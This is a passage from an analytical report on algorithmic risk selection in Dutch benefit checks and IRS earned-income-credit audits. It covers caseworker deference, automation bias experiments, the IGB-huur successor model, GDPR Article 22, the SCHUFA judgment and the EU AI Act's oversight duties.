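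Some of the evidence in favour of the model's cases is also weaker than it looks. The researchers pointed out that caseworkers telephoned in 140 of the model's 1,200 cases and in 83 of the other 1,200. Two-thirds of that gap comes from the rent files, whose comparison group the researchers judged unsuitable. In the childcare files, caseworkers telephoned in 96 of the model's cases and 77 of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

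The rent comparison failed because applicants in the comparison group had usually been checked shortly before. Caseworkers already had their documents and sent only 12 query letters in 600 cases, compared with 423 for the model's selections. The researchers suggested using the childcare comparison group for rent, since the model's results for the two allowances were similar. This does not solve the problem, because the model's selections for the two allowances could resemble each other while both differ from ordinary rent checks.

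### What the study could not test

The study cannot show whether parents selected by the model were more likely to lose their allowance than parents selected in another way, because the researchers drew 100 stopped files from each group. The samples would look the same even if caseworkers had stopped the allowance in 40 per cent of the model's cases and 10 per cent of the others. The study shows only how caseworkers handled files with similar outcomes, whereas deference would mainly affect the outcome itself.

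The service also considered the people in the comparison group risky, as the procedure's name showed. If caseworkers deferred to any high-risk label, they would have treated both groups equally harshly and the study would have found no difference. The study can test whether selection by the model influenced caseworkers more than selection by amount. Testing whether selection itself affected them would require files with no warning.

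The researchers did not judge whether the decisions were right, arguing that this was impossible because the rules and the available information had changed. They also did not publish how many documents or years of proof caseworkers had requested, although an official's suspicion could have had the greatest effect on these requests. The sample also excluded the label of intent or gross negligence, the most serious later consequence for many parents, because the data were in another system.

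Coders found no reference to nationality or criminal records in any of the files. This is evidence against open discrimination in the written record, but a caseworker could read a name and an income without mentioning them in the file.

The number of recognised victims is also weak evidence about the checks in the study. Leaving aside the groups made up entirely of victims, the compensation scheme had recognised 146 of the 500 childcare applicants selected by the model and 145 of the 500 in the comparison group. Among the model's applicants, it had recognised 35 of the 100 whose allowance the caseworker had stopped and 26 of the 100 whose allowance she had left unchanged. Many of those 26 must have suffered their injustice in another year or another procedure.

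In a note attached to the study, the two professors warned that caseworkers may have been needlessly harsh in all the groups. They recommended research into the causes and listed the mix of correct and incorrect applications that a caseworker receives as one possibility.

### What a correction rate of 60 to 70 per cent shows

The high correction rate could mean that the model was good at finding errors, that strict rules turned small defects into corrections, or that caseworkers expected to find something wrong. Suppose caseworkers corrected 65 of 100 selected files in a month. The rate would be the same whether all 65 families had claimed too much, or only 30 had and the other 35 had papers missing, with some of those 35 losing money only because the caseworker had looked at them with more suspicion than usual.

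Some evidence suggests that the model did find real errors. Many parents had their allowance reduced even though they answered the query letter completely, including 37 of the 83 letter recipients in the group with large cuts. Those corrections were presumably based on what the documents contained, although a small unpaid contribution could also have been the cause. Another sign is that, among files caseworkers left unchanged, a separate process later lowered the allowance in 32 of 100 cases from the model and 18 of 100 from the comparison group. The study does not give the reasons for these later reductions, which may reflect only unstable incomes. For rent allowance, the Ministerie van Financiën gave the example of a dwelling that does not qualify, where stopping the payment is plainly correct.

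But the model had learned largely from earlier corrections, so a high correction rate shows that it could predict what caseworkers would do, not that it could predict errors.

The stopped allowances fit the strict-rules explanation better. In 88 of the 100 files selected by the model that ended in a stop, the parent had not replied or had replied incompletely, and officials were instructed to stop the allowance in that situation. The published rate combines these stops with reductions based on a full set of documents, although the two are very different evidence about the model.

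The all-or-nothing rule probably explains the size of the debts better than the correction rate. It applied only to childcare allowance, yet caseworkers also corrected 60 to 70 per cent of the rent allowance files the model selected. For both allowances, claimants had to send documents, and payments stopped if the documents did not arrive.

Expectation is the hardest of the three to detect. There are signs that caseworkers did not simply confirm the selection. They raised the allowance in almost 6,000 of the roughly 92,000 checks, or about one in fifteen. Of the 100 childcare files from the model that they left unchanged, they cleared 57 without sending a query letter, which suggests that they were willing to clear a parent on the information they already had. They may still have deferred in a milder way, by clearing the obviously correct files and resolving the doubtful ones against the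 parent. A file with a missing €120, like the invented Visser family's, would be doubtful.

### Data that could separate the explanations

Much of the necessary information may still exist. Coders found a report on the substance of the check in 561 of the 600 childcare files from the model. The service could use these reports to classify each correction by cause, such as excessive hours, an unpaid contribution, a missing document or no reply. Nobody would have to decide an old case again, so the researchers' objection to judging the files does not apply. The classification would show how much of the correction rate consisted of errors about the care, the income or the rent.

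Caseworkers did not know whether a selected file had scored 0.5 or 0.95, so the score could not have influenced how they treated it. Comparing corrections at different scores would therefore be another way to test the model. If the model detected real errors, corrections for such errors should have become more common as the score rose. If they were equally common at every score, the high correction rate would have had more to do with how caseworkers checked files. The test would work only for corrections with a known cause, since the score may also have predicted who would fail to reply.

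Researchers could estimate how selection affected families by comparing the final awards and debts of parents who scored just above and just below the cut-off, which moved with the number of available caseworkers. The difference would reflect the combined effect of the check and the rules.

To isolate the effect of caseworkers' expectations, the service would need files without a warning. The randomly selected applications might serve, but the Ministerie van Financiën did not explain whether the caseworkers who checked them knew they were random. If they did not know, the service could compare their decisions on random and model-selected files with the same defect, such as one unproven payment. If they did know, it could take a set of old files, remove any record of how they were selected, add "high risk" to a random half and give them all to caseworkers who had never seen them. Any difference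 between the halves in how much proof the caseworkers requested, or in how they resolved a doubtful payment, would measure deference to the selection.

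## Whether officials question a score when they can see it and its reasons

Researchers have run similar experiments, but participants saw a prediction and made decisions about teachers instead of families. In *Public Administration Meets Artificial Intelligence*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc argue that research on algorithms in government must take seriously officials' cognitive biases and the organisational problems they can cause. They tested for two such biases in three experiments in the Netherlands.

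### Three experiments on advice and stereotypes

The two tendencies were automation bias and *selective adherence*, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about the person concerned.

In the first experiment, 605 participants received a prediction of how teachers would perform, from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other evidence that contradicted it. People who trust machines too much would be more willing to ignore the contrary evidence when the prediction came from an algorithm, but the researchers found no sign of this.

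The second experiment, with 904 participants, repeated the comparison and varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. It made no significant difference whether an algorithm or an expert had made the prediction.

Selective adherence can produce unequal results even when the advice itself is fair. Suppose a tool wrongly flags 10 of every 100 people in each of two groups, and officials follow six of those warnings in the first group and four in the second. The first group then suffers 50% more errors. If the tool also wrongly flags twice as many people in the first group, and officials follow warnings at the same rates as before, they wrongly act against 12 people in the first group and four in the second. The gap is now threefold because the tool's bias multiplies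 the officials' bias.

The researchers ran the third experiment with 1,345 civil servants shortly after the benefits scandal. They again found no automation bias, but this time no selective adherence either. They suggested that the scandal had made civil servants more aware of discrimination and of bias in algorithms. That is plausible, but they had no comparable group from before the scandal. Civil servants may always have been more careful than the earlier participants, or may have guessed the purpose of a question about a minority teacher and answered accordingly. If the researchers' explanation is right, the effect could fade as people forget the scandal.

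The result does not rule out a modest bias either. If the 1,345 civil servants had been split into four equal groups and half of each had followed the advice, the margin of error on the difference between two groups would be about 7.6 percentage points. An effect of five points could then easily go unnoticed.

These experiments also don't show how far officials defer to advice in general, because they compare deference to an algorithm with deference to a human expert. If 70 per cent of participants follow a mistaken algorithm and 70 per cent follow a mistaken expert, the experiment finds no automation bias, even though most participants deferred. For a parent in the benefits scandal, it would hardly have mattered whether the caseworker trusted a model or a colleague's tip. The experiments do count against the idea that a machine's advice has special authority over officials.

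### From a questionnaire to a caseload

A survey experiment shows participants the contrary evidence, which a caseworker usually has to find for herself. In the invented example of the Vissers, who paid €120 but didn't send proof, nothing in the file contradicts the selection, and the caseworker won't learn that they paid unless she asks again. Someone who sensibly weighs two conflicting documents in a questionnaire might still decide not to phone the Vissers when working in an office.

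The stakes also differ between real casework and experiments. Suppose half an hour of extra work would turn up the missing statement in one case out of three. Under the all-or-nothing rule, that work would save the family €8,400 one time in three, or €2,800 on average. But a caseworker with forty files to close by Friday would have half an hour less for the others. In an experiment, nobody loses anything either way, so participants are free to be careful.

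Caseworkers also heard little about the corrections they got wrong. The model's selections led to only about six objections for every 100 corrections, and the parents least able to deal with official letters were probably the least likely to object. But the service could discover an allowance wrongly left in place when it calculated the final award.

Earlier research suggests that these conditions may matter. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) reviews this research and reports that complex tasks and time pressure can increase people's reliance on decision support, while having to answer to others for a decision reduces it. It also describes the opposite tendency, *algorithm aversion*, in which people prefer human judgement even when they have evidence that the algorithm is more accurate. An official who ignored every warning would spare some honest parents a letter, but would also let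 real mistakes grow into large debts.

The same study examined actual decisions at a US hotline for reports of child maltreatment, where staff see a risk score on their screens to help them decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault had made some of the scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

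These officials could question a score because they could compare it with other information, including what the caller had told them. Either error, leaving a child in danger or sending investigators to a blameless family, was serious and could also have consequences for the officials. In the Dutch benefits service, by contrast, the harm from a needless correction fell almost entirely on the parent. The hotline study is therefore good evidence that people can catch a machine's errors under favourable conditions, but weaker evidence about a caseworker whose main source of information is a family that has not replied.

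### Whether an explanation helps

An official who knows why a system flagged someone can in principle notice that the reason is bad. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested this in *'Just like I thought'* by showing Dutch police officers a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. Officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional judgement. Adding an explanation did not affect their trust.

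The result does not suggest that officials will start to question a recommendation once they see the reasons for it. However, trusting a recommendation is not quite the same as agreeing with a wrong one, and a patrol decision differs from a decision about an allowance. The result also resembles selective adherence, in that people accept advice that matches what they already believe. An explanation would then help most when an official already has doubts and so needs it least.

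The kind of reason probably matters too. A caseworker can look up whether an applicant owns the home she claims to rent, and close the case if she doesn't. But if the reason is that applicants whose rent is a round number make more mistakes, nothing in this applicant's file can refute it, because it is a claim about other people. It can only make the caseworker more or less suspicious.

### The Dutch successor model

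The benefits service has since built a model that shows caseworkers why each case was selected. It began developing this treatment choice model (*behandelkeuzemodel*) in 2020, after its managers concluded that the old model left too little room for tailored treatment. The version for rent allowance was later called IGB-huur (*Indicatiegericht Behandelen Huurtoeslag*, or indication-based handling of rent allowance). In its letters to parliament, the Ministry of Finance treats the two names as the old and new names of one model.

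The developers did not want to reuse the old examples of right and wrong applications, so they dropped machine learning. The Ministerie van Financiën explained in November 2021 that employees drew on practical experience to choose the new model's indicators, such as a rent that changes three times in quick succession. The indicators have no weights, and an application that meets any one of them may be selected. Caseworkers now know why an application was selected, which they did not under the old model, and they tell the applicant. The new model can also lead to outcomes other than a correction, such as personal guidance for an applicant who is struggling with the form.

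This design breaks the old model's feedback loop, but officials' past impressions still have an influence because many of the indicators came from their experience.

#### The first pilot

The ministry told parliament that the first pilot would cover 500 rent allowance applications. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Verzenden Kamerbrief IGB-Huur* (2025), a set of internal notes to the state secretary, corrects this, stating that caseworkers handled only 150 during the pilot, which ran from April to December 2021.

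Caseworkers and applicants liked knowing why an application had been selected, and applicants valued being able to discuss it by telephone. These conversations took time, and because the service kept paying the allowance during the check, a longer check meant a larger sum to recover if the award turned out to be too high.

According to the notes, the indicators "seemed" right, based on an evaluation with the caseworkers. This is weak support because the service had consulted caseworkers when it chose the indicators. An applicant may also appreciate an explanation that leads the official to the wrong conclusion. The pilot showed that giving reasons is practical and popular, but it did not test whether caseworkers rejected bad reasons.

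#### Two readings of the same indicator

The second pilot used nine selection criteria, and the ministry wrote down why each might point to an error. Several of its explanations give both an innocent and a suspicious reason. An applicant who needs several attempts to enter her rent may be unsure of the right amount, or may be testing which amount gets her more money. A tenant whose rent is exactly at the legal limit may have mistaken the limit for the amount she was supposed to enter, or may have chosen it to stay eligible.

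Seeing the indicator does not show a caseworker whether an applicant struggles with forms or is trying to get away with something. She will probably telephone to help if she thinks the applicant is struggling, but the same indicator will look like evidence of cunning if she thinks the applicant is dishonest. Selective adherence could enter a transparent system in this way, even though no criterion refers to ethnicity or nationality.

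The criteria for service charges were more neutral. Many tenants do not understand what counts as a service charge, so the model checked for signs of specific misunderstandings, such as an applicant seeming to have included her own energy bill. An official given such a reason knows what mistake the applicant may have made and can ask her about it.

#### The second pilot

Before the second pilot, in 2024, officials saw a legal difficulty. They needed real cases to find out whether the model over-selected certain groups, but if it did, people in those groups would already have faced repayment demands they might otherwise have avoided. The officials considered selecting applications without checking them, but that would not show whether the criteria worked. They also considered checking applications without changing any award, but that would mean asking people for documents for no purpose and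 leaving in place awards the service knew were too high. They recommended the full procedure with an evaluation halfway through, and the state secretary agreed.

Over seven monthly runs, the service selected 2,400 applications, about 1,600 using the criteria and 800 at random. After three runs the Ministerie van Financiën found that the criteria over-selected younger applicants, single people without children, people whose rent was high relative to their income, and people without Dutch nationality:

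| Nationality | All rent allowance recipients | Selected by the criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 86% | 76% |
| Other EU | 5% | 10% |
| Other | 9% | 14% |

On these figures, someone without Dutch nationality was about 1.9 times as likely to be selected as a Dutch recipient. The same calculation for the old model's rent allowance selections gives a ratio of about six. The comparison is rough, because the share of recipients without Dutch nationality was 7 per cent in the earlier analysis and 14 per cent in this one. Still, the disparity seems much smaller, though still present, in the new model, which used no personal characteristics.

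The ministry could not yet tell whether the difference had a good explanation. The service continued the pilot but postponed the final award for all 2,400 applicants so that it could reverse any correction that proved discriminatory. This is a better safeguard than the old model had, although a family may still have to live on a reduced allowance for some months before a correction is reversed.

The service called a criterion effective if applications selected by it led to a change in the advance more often than applications drawn at random. By May 2025, two of the nine criteria had passed this test without showing unexpected bias:

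- the applicant appears to own the home, in which case the law gives no right to rent allowance;
- someone with a relationship to the applicant is registered at the same address but is missing from the application.

Results were still pending for two others, a large change in the rent and a large gap between the tenant's and the landlord's figures. The service could not establish that the remaining five worked, or saw no point in keeping them after the changes to rent allowance due in 2026. Seven of the nine indicators had not qualified for the model at that stage, though most had a sensible rationale.

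The measure of effectiveness has a weakness that bears on deference. When the criteria selected an application, caseworkers knew why, so they knew where to look. Suppose that 20 per cent of both the selected and the random applications contain an error. If caseworkers find all the errors when they have a reason and half when they do not, they correct 20 per cent of the selected applications and 10 per cent of the random ones. The criterion then looks twice as effective as random selection, even though it does not predict errors. The service could rule this out by giving some random files a false reason, or by hiding the reason for some of the selected ones.

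The problem is probably small for home ownership, because a property register can settle the question whatever the caseworker expects. The second criterion requires more judgement. Two registered people may form one household or be relatives living separately in a divided house, and a caseworker told to look for a missing partner may be too ready to find one.

State secretary Sandra Palmen told parliament on 19 May 2025 that the service would start using the model with these two criteria on 1 June. The Ministerie van Financiën wrote that the criteria ensured that no group was selected more often unfairly or without an objective explanation. This still allows unequal selection that has an objective explanation. The service still draws applications at random to check for effectiveness and bias, and it has not ruled out adding the two unfinished criteria later. In a summary of its policy on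 algorithms, Dienst Toeslagen calls random samples the foundation of its supervision. IGB-huur covers only rent allowance, so it has not replaced the old model for childcare.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

The legal protection against automated decisions depends on a person noticing when the machine is wrong. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards. Dutch law uses the last exception to let public bodies make automated decisions where a public task requires it, but not on the basis of profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. A public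 body that scores applicants by risk therefore has a strong reason to have an official make the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice has made it harder to use human review in name only. Its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023 concerned a German credit agency that calculated how likely people were to repay loans and passed the figure to banks. The agency argued that the banks made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was poor. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the customer could not get an explanation from the agency, which knew how the score was calculated, and the bank generally would not have one to give.

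Under the SCHUFA judgment, the answer for the old Dutch model is mixed. Caseworkers did not see the score, and they left some awards unchanged and raised others, so the final result did not follow from the score as a bank's refusal followed from SCHUFA's. The 56 addresses that officials proposed as suspicious only because of a score are closer to the SCHUFA case, although proposing them did not yet settle what anyone was owed.

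A simpler argument against the old model is that selection itself delayed a new applicant's payments, without any official deciding to delay them. If going several months without the allowance "significantly" affects a low-income household, the automated selection could count as a decision under Article 22, however carefully the caseworker later read the file. No court has ruled on this for the Dutch model.

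The Dutch data protection authority later made a similar distinction when it advised the government on risk selection. It concluded that public bodies do not need specific legislation for automated selection based on profiling, as long as any consequences for the person begin only after meaningful human intervention. The first IGB-huur pilot met that condition better than the old model had, because payment continued during the check.

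Continuing to pay during a check can leave a tenant in debt. Suppose she applies for €300 a month, is entitled to €200, and waits four months for the result. If the service pays during the check, she ends up owing €400. If it withholds payment, she is €800 short until the check ends. The debt is easier for most tenants to bear, provided that the service recovers only the €400 and on terms they can afford.

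### What counts as human intervention

A decision still falls under Article 22 if an official signs whatever the system proposes. Under the European data protection authorities' guidelines on the article, the official's intervention must be more than a token gesture, and the official must have the authority and competence to change the outcome and must consider all the relevant data. In its 2025 guidance, the Dutch authority asks organisations to examine the people who carry out the review, the technology and its design, the work process, and how the organisation governs all of this.

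The caseworkers who checked the old model's selections partly meet this test because they could clear a file themselves. But they could not see the reason for a selection, so they could not judge whether it made sense, and their instructions left them little choice when a reply was incomplete. They had more authority when a parent was obviously entitled to the money than in doubtful cases, where human judgement would have been most useful.

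The Dutch government told parliament that human intervention is always meaningful in the organisations examined, because an employee always deals with the substance of a selected file before any decision with legal effect. But the fact that an employee handles the file first does not show that the intervention is meaningful. Caseworkers also dealt with every file the old model selected, and parents still lost a year's allowance over one document. *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties*, a study of risk selection tools in Dutch public bodies, examined training, knowledge and capacity as well as the intervention itself, and recommended building up the expertise to assess such tools.

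Human review could not have protected a family like the Vissers from the all-or-nothing rule, because even the most careful caseworker had to apply it. Article 22 protects people from automated decisions made without human involvement, so it does not address this problem.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware that they may rely on it too much (which the article calls automation bias), and disregard or reverse its output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

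Making officials aware of bias may help somewhat. If Alon-Barkat and Busuioc have correctly explained their third experiment, a national scandal made civil servants less willing to follow a stereotype. A training module is a much milder reminder, though, and it doesn't give officials more time to make a phone call. The duty to provide support in Article 26 of the EU AI Act could help parents more than the duty of awareness in Article 14, if regulators interpret support to include a manageable caseload.

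These duties depend on how the Act classifies the tool. Annex III lists as high-risk the systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A childcare or rent allowance could well count as such a benefit. It is less clear whether a model that only picks applications for checking "evaluates eligibility". A developer could also invoke an exemption for systems that perform only a preparatory task, but it does not apply to systems that profile people, as the old Dutch model did.

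IGB-huur probably falls outside these provisions for a different reason. The Act defines an AI system by its ability to infer how to generate its output, and is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people, such as IGB-huur's two fixed criteria. The old model, with weights learned from past cases, was more likely to count as AI, although the status of a simple regression is debatable. When a public body replaces a learned model with a few plain rules, the Act's oversight duties may therefore no longer apply, but the opacity that made them necessary may also be gone. Data protection and equal treatment law still apply.

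The high-risk duties are not yet in force. They were due in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. From then on, a person affected by a decision based on one of these systems will also be able to ask for an explanation of the system's role.

Tax authorities have fewer requirements to prepare for. Annex III does not list the selection of tax returns for audit, and under the recitals, systems that tax and customs authorities use for administrative proceedings are not classed as high-risk law enforcement systems. Two offices in the same tax administration could therefore use similar risk scores, but the Act would require only the office that pays allowances to guard its staff against automation bias.

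## How the IRS selects returns and handles the ones it flags

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) pays benefits as well as collecting taxes, as the Dutch tax administration did. The largest of these benefits is the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), for people with low earnings from work. The credit is *refundable*, meaning that the IRS pays claimants the difference if the credit exceeds the tax they owe. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 31 million households receive the EITC, at a yearly cost of $64 billion.

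The IRS audited about 0.5 per cent of all individual returns for 2014 and 1.4 per cent of those claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC). It chooses returns in many ways. In one, a statistical score ranks returns and an employee reads the high-scoring ones before anyone opens an audit. In another, used mainly for the EITC, software flags and ranks returns, then starts the audits itself.

### The DIF score

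The IRS calls the first score the Discriminant Function, or DIF, score. A discriminant function is a formula for telling two groups apart. Analysts start with returns whose correct tax they already know and divide them into those on which an audit changed the tax substantially and those on which it changed the tax little or not at all. They then look for the weighted combination of items on the return that best separates the groups. The more a new return resembles the first group, the higher its score. The IRS ranks returns by this score. *Tax Administration* (1999), a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, describes the aim as choosing returns on which auditors are most likely to find errors and recommend a change. The IRS keeps the formula secret so that taxpayers cannot adjust their returns to lower their scores.

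The choice of what to predict affects who gets audited. The IRS's selection algorithm has historically predicted whether a taxpayer misreported, according to *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022). Suppose one return has a 90 per cent chance of a $500 error and another has a 30 per cent chance of a $20,000 error. A model that predicts only whether there is an error ranks the first higher, although auditing the second would recover $6,000 on average and auditing the first only $450.

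The examples for the formula come from the National Research Program, which audits a statistical sample of returns. Examiners check these returns almost line by line, and between 2010 and 2014 they checked about 13,500 to 15,500 a year. The IRS stratifies the sample, drawing more heavily on some groups, and analysts later weight the results to match the population. Because the program includes people nobody suspected, analysts can learn what an ordinary correct return looks like. The Dutch analysts, by contrast, took many of their examples from people officials had already singled out.

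Research audits select returns at random, but Elzayn and colleagues note that these audits can still miss income, mainly among the richest taxpayers. The IRS manual's *Classification of NRP Returns* (2023) describes the choice of which issues to examine on a sampled return as fully automated.

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the IRS, wanted the agency to use the results of ordinary audits to improve the formula too. TIGTA's *Improvements in Return Scoring and Resource Allocation* (2019) reports that the IRS refused, saying that the research data supported its models and that the ordinary audit results gave it nothing to act on. Ordinary audits are far more numerous, but they cover only returns that the IRS already thought suspicious, so a model trained on them can reproduce those suspicions. The IRS could still use them to check whether high-scoring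 returns really had more errors. In another audit, TIGTA asked the agency's research office to keep its documentation of the scoring method and model development up to date. The IRS agreed to write a document setting out the steps of the process in order.

After a return is scored, an employee called a *classifier* reads it, decides whether it deserves an audit and marks the items to examine. In the 2006 text of its manual, the IRS told classifiers to expect to spend much of their time screening returns above the DIF cut-off. In a hypothetical case, a return scores high because the taxpayer deducted an unusually large gift to charity. The classifier finds a plausible explanation in the attached papers and sets the return aside. She sends another forward because its travel costs look too high for the business described. The examiner begins that audit with a question about travel, which the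 taxpayer can answer. Classifiers could also defer to the score, since they know it is why they received the returns, but they have to find a reason in the paperwork before they send a return forward.

### The Dependent Database

Most EITC audits start without that reading. The main tool is the Dependent Database, a program that checks the children and other dependants on a return. It grew out of the Taxpayer Relief Act of 1997, in which Congress gave the IRS money to reduce errors in the credit and access to federal child support records. In its *Privacy Impact Assessment*, the IRS says that a rule "fires" when a return meets its condition, and the program then flags the return.

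Many of the rules concern who may claim a child. A claimant must be related to the child in one of several listed ways, for example as a parent, grandparent, aunt or uncle, and must have lived with the child for more than half the year. The program compares the return with two outside records. The Federal Case Registry contains child support orders and custody information, and the Social Security Administration's Kidlink links children to their birth parents. According to GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024), the program automatically flags a return that contradicts either record and is less likely to flag one that the records appear to confirm.

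A second model then scores the flagged returns. Until 2024 this was SRA, which used patterns in past audits to predict whether an audit would end in a "change" or "no change". It had 44 rules predicting a change, each with a confidence value. The software ranked returns by their total score and selected the highest-scoring ones until it reached the planned number of audits.

GAO found a flaw in the calculation. A return could trigger all the rules that another did, plus more, and still receive a lower score, because the score depended on both the sum of the confidence values and the number of rules triggered. For example, if the score were an average, a return that triggered one rule with a value of 0.9 would score 0.9, while a return that triggered the same rule and another with a value of 0.5 would score 0.7, even though there is more reason to doubt the second return.

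Some of the program's risk scores differed by the taxpayer's sex, and the IRS had not updated them since 2001. It had tested the rules that year but could not produce the original reasons for them. IRS officials answered that most of the rules check legal conditions, such as relationship and residence, and that the agency reviews their performance every year. TIGTA's *The Earned Income Tax Credit Examination Compliance Strategy Can Be Improved* (2021) had also recommended revising the scoring so that the riskiest cases received the highest scores.

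The program does most of the selecting. In the fiscal year 2022, the division responsible for these credits carried out 326,850 audits. The Dependent Database supplied 264,577 of them, or 81 per cent, and manual classification only 4,260, or 1.3 per cent. IRS officials told GAO that the employees who examine the returns do not write the selection rules. That separation keeps an examiner from choosing whom to pursue, but it also means that the person who knows how a case turned out is not the person who can change the rule.

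### A correspondence audit from the notice to the end

Marcus Reed, a hypothetical warehouse worker, has raised his niece since her mother fell ill. He claims a $3,000 credit, which he may do as her uncle if she has lived with him for more than half the year. The IRS cannot confirm the relationship through Kidlink, which records only birth parents. The Federal Case Registry still lists the girl as living with her mother, who once received public assistance for her, and nobody has reported the move. His return triggers the rules even though he filed it honestly.

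The IRS sends Marcus a notice, called CP 75, to tell him that it is holding the part of his refund that comes from the credit and to ask him for documents. An audit carried out by letter is called a *correspondence audit*. About 94 per cent of EITC audits for 2014 were of this kind, and in about two-thirds the IRS had not yet paid the refund.

Marcus has to prove that he is the girl's uncle and that she lives with him. He will probably need birth certificates for several family members and a letter from her school. If these satisfy the examiner, the IRS closes the audit with "no change" and releases the $3,000. Otherwise, it proposes to deny the credit, and he can send more evidence or appeal.

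If Marcus sends nothing, the IRS disallows the credit without an examiner having to find that the girl lives elsewhere. It issues a formal notice of its decision, the *notice of deficiency*. If Marcus also misses the deadline for going to court, he loses the $3,000.

An honest claimant may not reply because, for example, she has moved, did not understand the notice, or could not get the papers in time. Professional preparers had filled in 55 per cent of the EITC returns selected for audit in 2022, but only 3 per cent of the taxpayers had professional representation during the audit, according to *EITC Audits* by the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS that helps taxpayers. Many preparers are not allowed to represent clients before the IRS. The telephone line for people under audit connected only 44 per cent of callers to a person between October 2022 and July 2023.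 Those who wrote instead often waited, because on average 66 per cent of audit mail was overdue in fiscal year 2022.

Staffing explains part of this. In 2019, 1,094 examiners conducted 559,369 correspondence audits, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service. That is about 511 each, or roughly two every working day. The IRS can handle this volume because software runs much of the process, including cases in which the taxpayer never replies. The Taxpayer Advocate Service has repeatedly asked the IRS to give each taxpayer who responds a named examiner with a direct telephone number. The IRS refused in a reply printed in the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Correspondence Audits*, calling these audits an efficient way to deal with suspected underreporting.

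They are efficient for the agency but can be slow for the taxpayer. The Taxpayer Advocate Service reported that audits of people with incomes below $50,000 took 340 days on average in fiscal year 2021. At that pace, if an audit of Marcus opened on 1 March, he would learn the result in early February, around the time he needed to file his next return.

The IRS defends its attention to the earned income tax credit (EITC) by saying that EITC audits are narrow and quick, so it can do many of them, and that the estimated rate of improper payments is about 25 per cent. A contributor to the tax law blog Procedurally Taxing objected in *How Did We Get Here* that improper EITC payments came to $16 billion, or 3.6 per cent of the $441 billion in tax that the IRS estimated went unpaid. The contributor argued that a duty to audit some EITC returns does not justify an "assembly-line approach" to the poorest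 taxpayers. Both percentages can be right, since a quarter of the credit may go to people who do not qualify while other taxpayers owe most of the unpaid tax.

### How silence enters the statistics

The IRS closed nearly 260,000 EITC audits in fiscal year 2022. According to the Taxpayer Advocate Service, almost 38 per cent ended because the taxpayer never responded. In another 25 per cent, the taxpayer took part but neither agreed with the result nor appealed. Nearly 18 per cent ended with no change. GAO reports a lower non-response rate, 25 to 36 per cent between 2017 and 2022, for audits that the Dependent Database selected.

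The IRS judges how well it selects returns mainly by the *no-change rate*, the share of audits that leave the return unchanged. A low rate is supposed to mean that the agency is leaving honest taxpayers alone. But when a taxpayer does not reply before the refund is paid, the IRS withholds the money and counts the audit as a change. The selection model is then credited with a success even if the return was correct and the taxpayer never opened the letter.

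Leaving out audits that the taxpayer did not see through can greatly raise the no-change rate. Of every 100 EITC audits closed in 2022, 18 ended with no change. Excluding the 38 in which nobody replied raises the rate to 18 out of 62, or 29 per cent. Also excluding the 25 in which the taxpayer dropped out raises it to 18 out of 37, or 49 per cent. The usual figure of 18 per cent does not measure the share of selected claimants who were entitled to the credit. The 49 per cent figure is probably too high an estimate of that share, because people with weak claims have more reason to give up.

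It is unclear how many of the taxpayers who did not respond qualified. IRS officials told GAO that past research had not suggested a large number, but accepted that some likely did. The National Taxpayer Advocate suspects that some did not respond because they found the process difficult. Neither view is easy to test, because the IRS has not heard from these taxpayers.

The results then influence later audits. The division plans its monthly workload with a tool that uses past no-change, default and response rates, and the SRA model was also trained on past audits. GAO warned that the IRS could end up selecting returns whose filers tend not to respond instead of returns with errors. The Dutch model could have had the same problem, because its training data did not separate missing papers from real errors. The scoring model that replaced SRA in 2024 showed a further sign of this problem in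 its pilot, where it had a lower no-change rate but also selected a high share of audits that ended by default.

GAO recommended that the IRS calculate the rate in three ways: for all audits, excluding all defaults, and excluding audits in which the taxpayer never replied. It also suggested judging the system by the revenue it protects. That would help distinguish large errors from small ones, but a refund withheld from someone who has not replied presumably counts as revenue protected, so this measure may have the same flaw as the rate.

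Congress allows the IRS to correct "mathematical and clerical" errors without an audit or a notice of deficiency. In 2011 the IRS concluded that the Federal Case Registry was not reliable enough for these corrections, but it kept using the registry to choose returns for audit, where officials regard it as a strong indicator of risk. This distinction is sensible as long as someone examines evidence during the audit. But when the taxpayer doesn't reply, the IRS refuses the credit, and the only evidence against her may be a record that the agency would not consider sufficient on its own.

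### Racial disparities in audits

The IRS does not ask for a taxpayer's race, so its records do not show audit rates by race. Elzayn and colleagues, who included economists at the IRS and the Treasury, estimated those rates from about 148 million returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits. They published the final version of their study in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025.

They first estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from her first name, surname and neighbourhood. The method uses Bayes' rule and assumes that the three are independent among people of the same race. Suppose 12 per cent of people are Black, which gives odds of 0.12 to 0.88, or 0.136. If a taxpayer's first name is three times as common among Black people as among others, her surname twice as common and her neighbourhood four times as common, the odds become 0.136 × 3 × 2 × 4 = 3.27, and the probability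 is 3.27/4.27, or 77 per cent.

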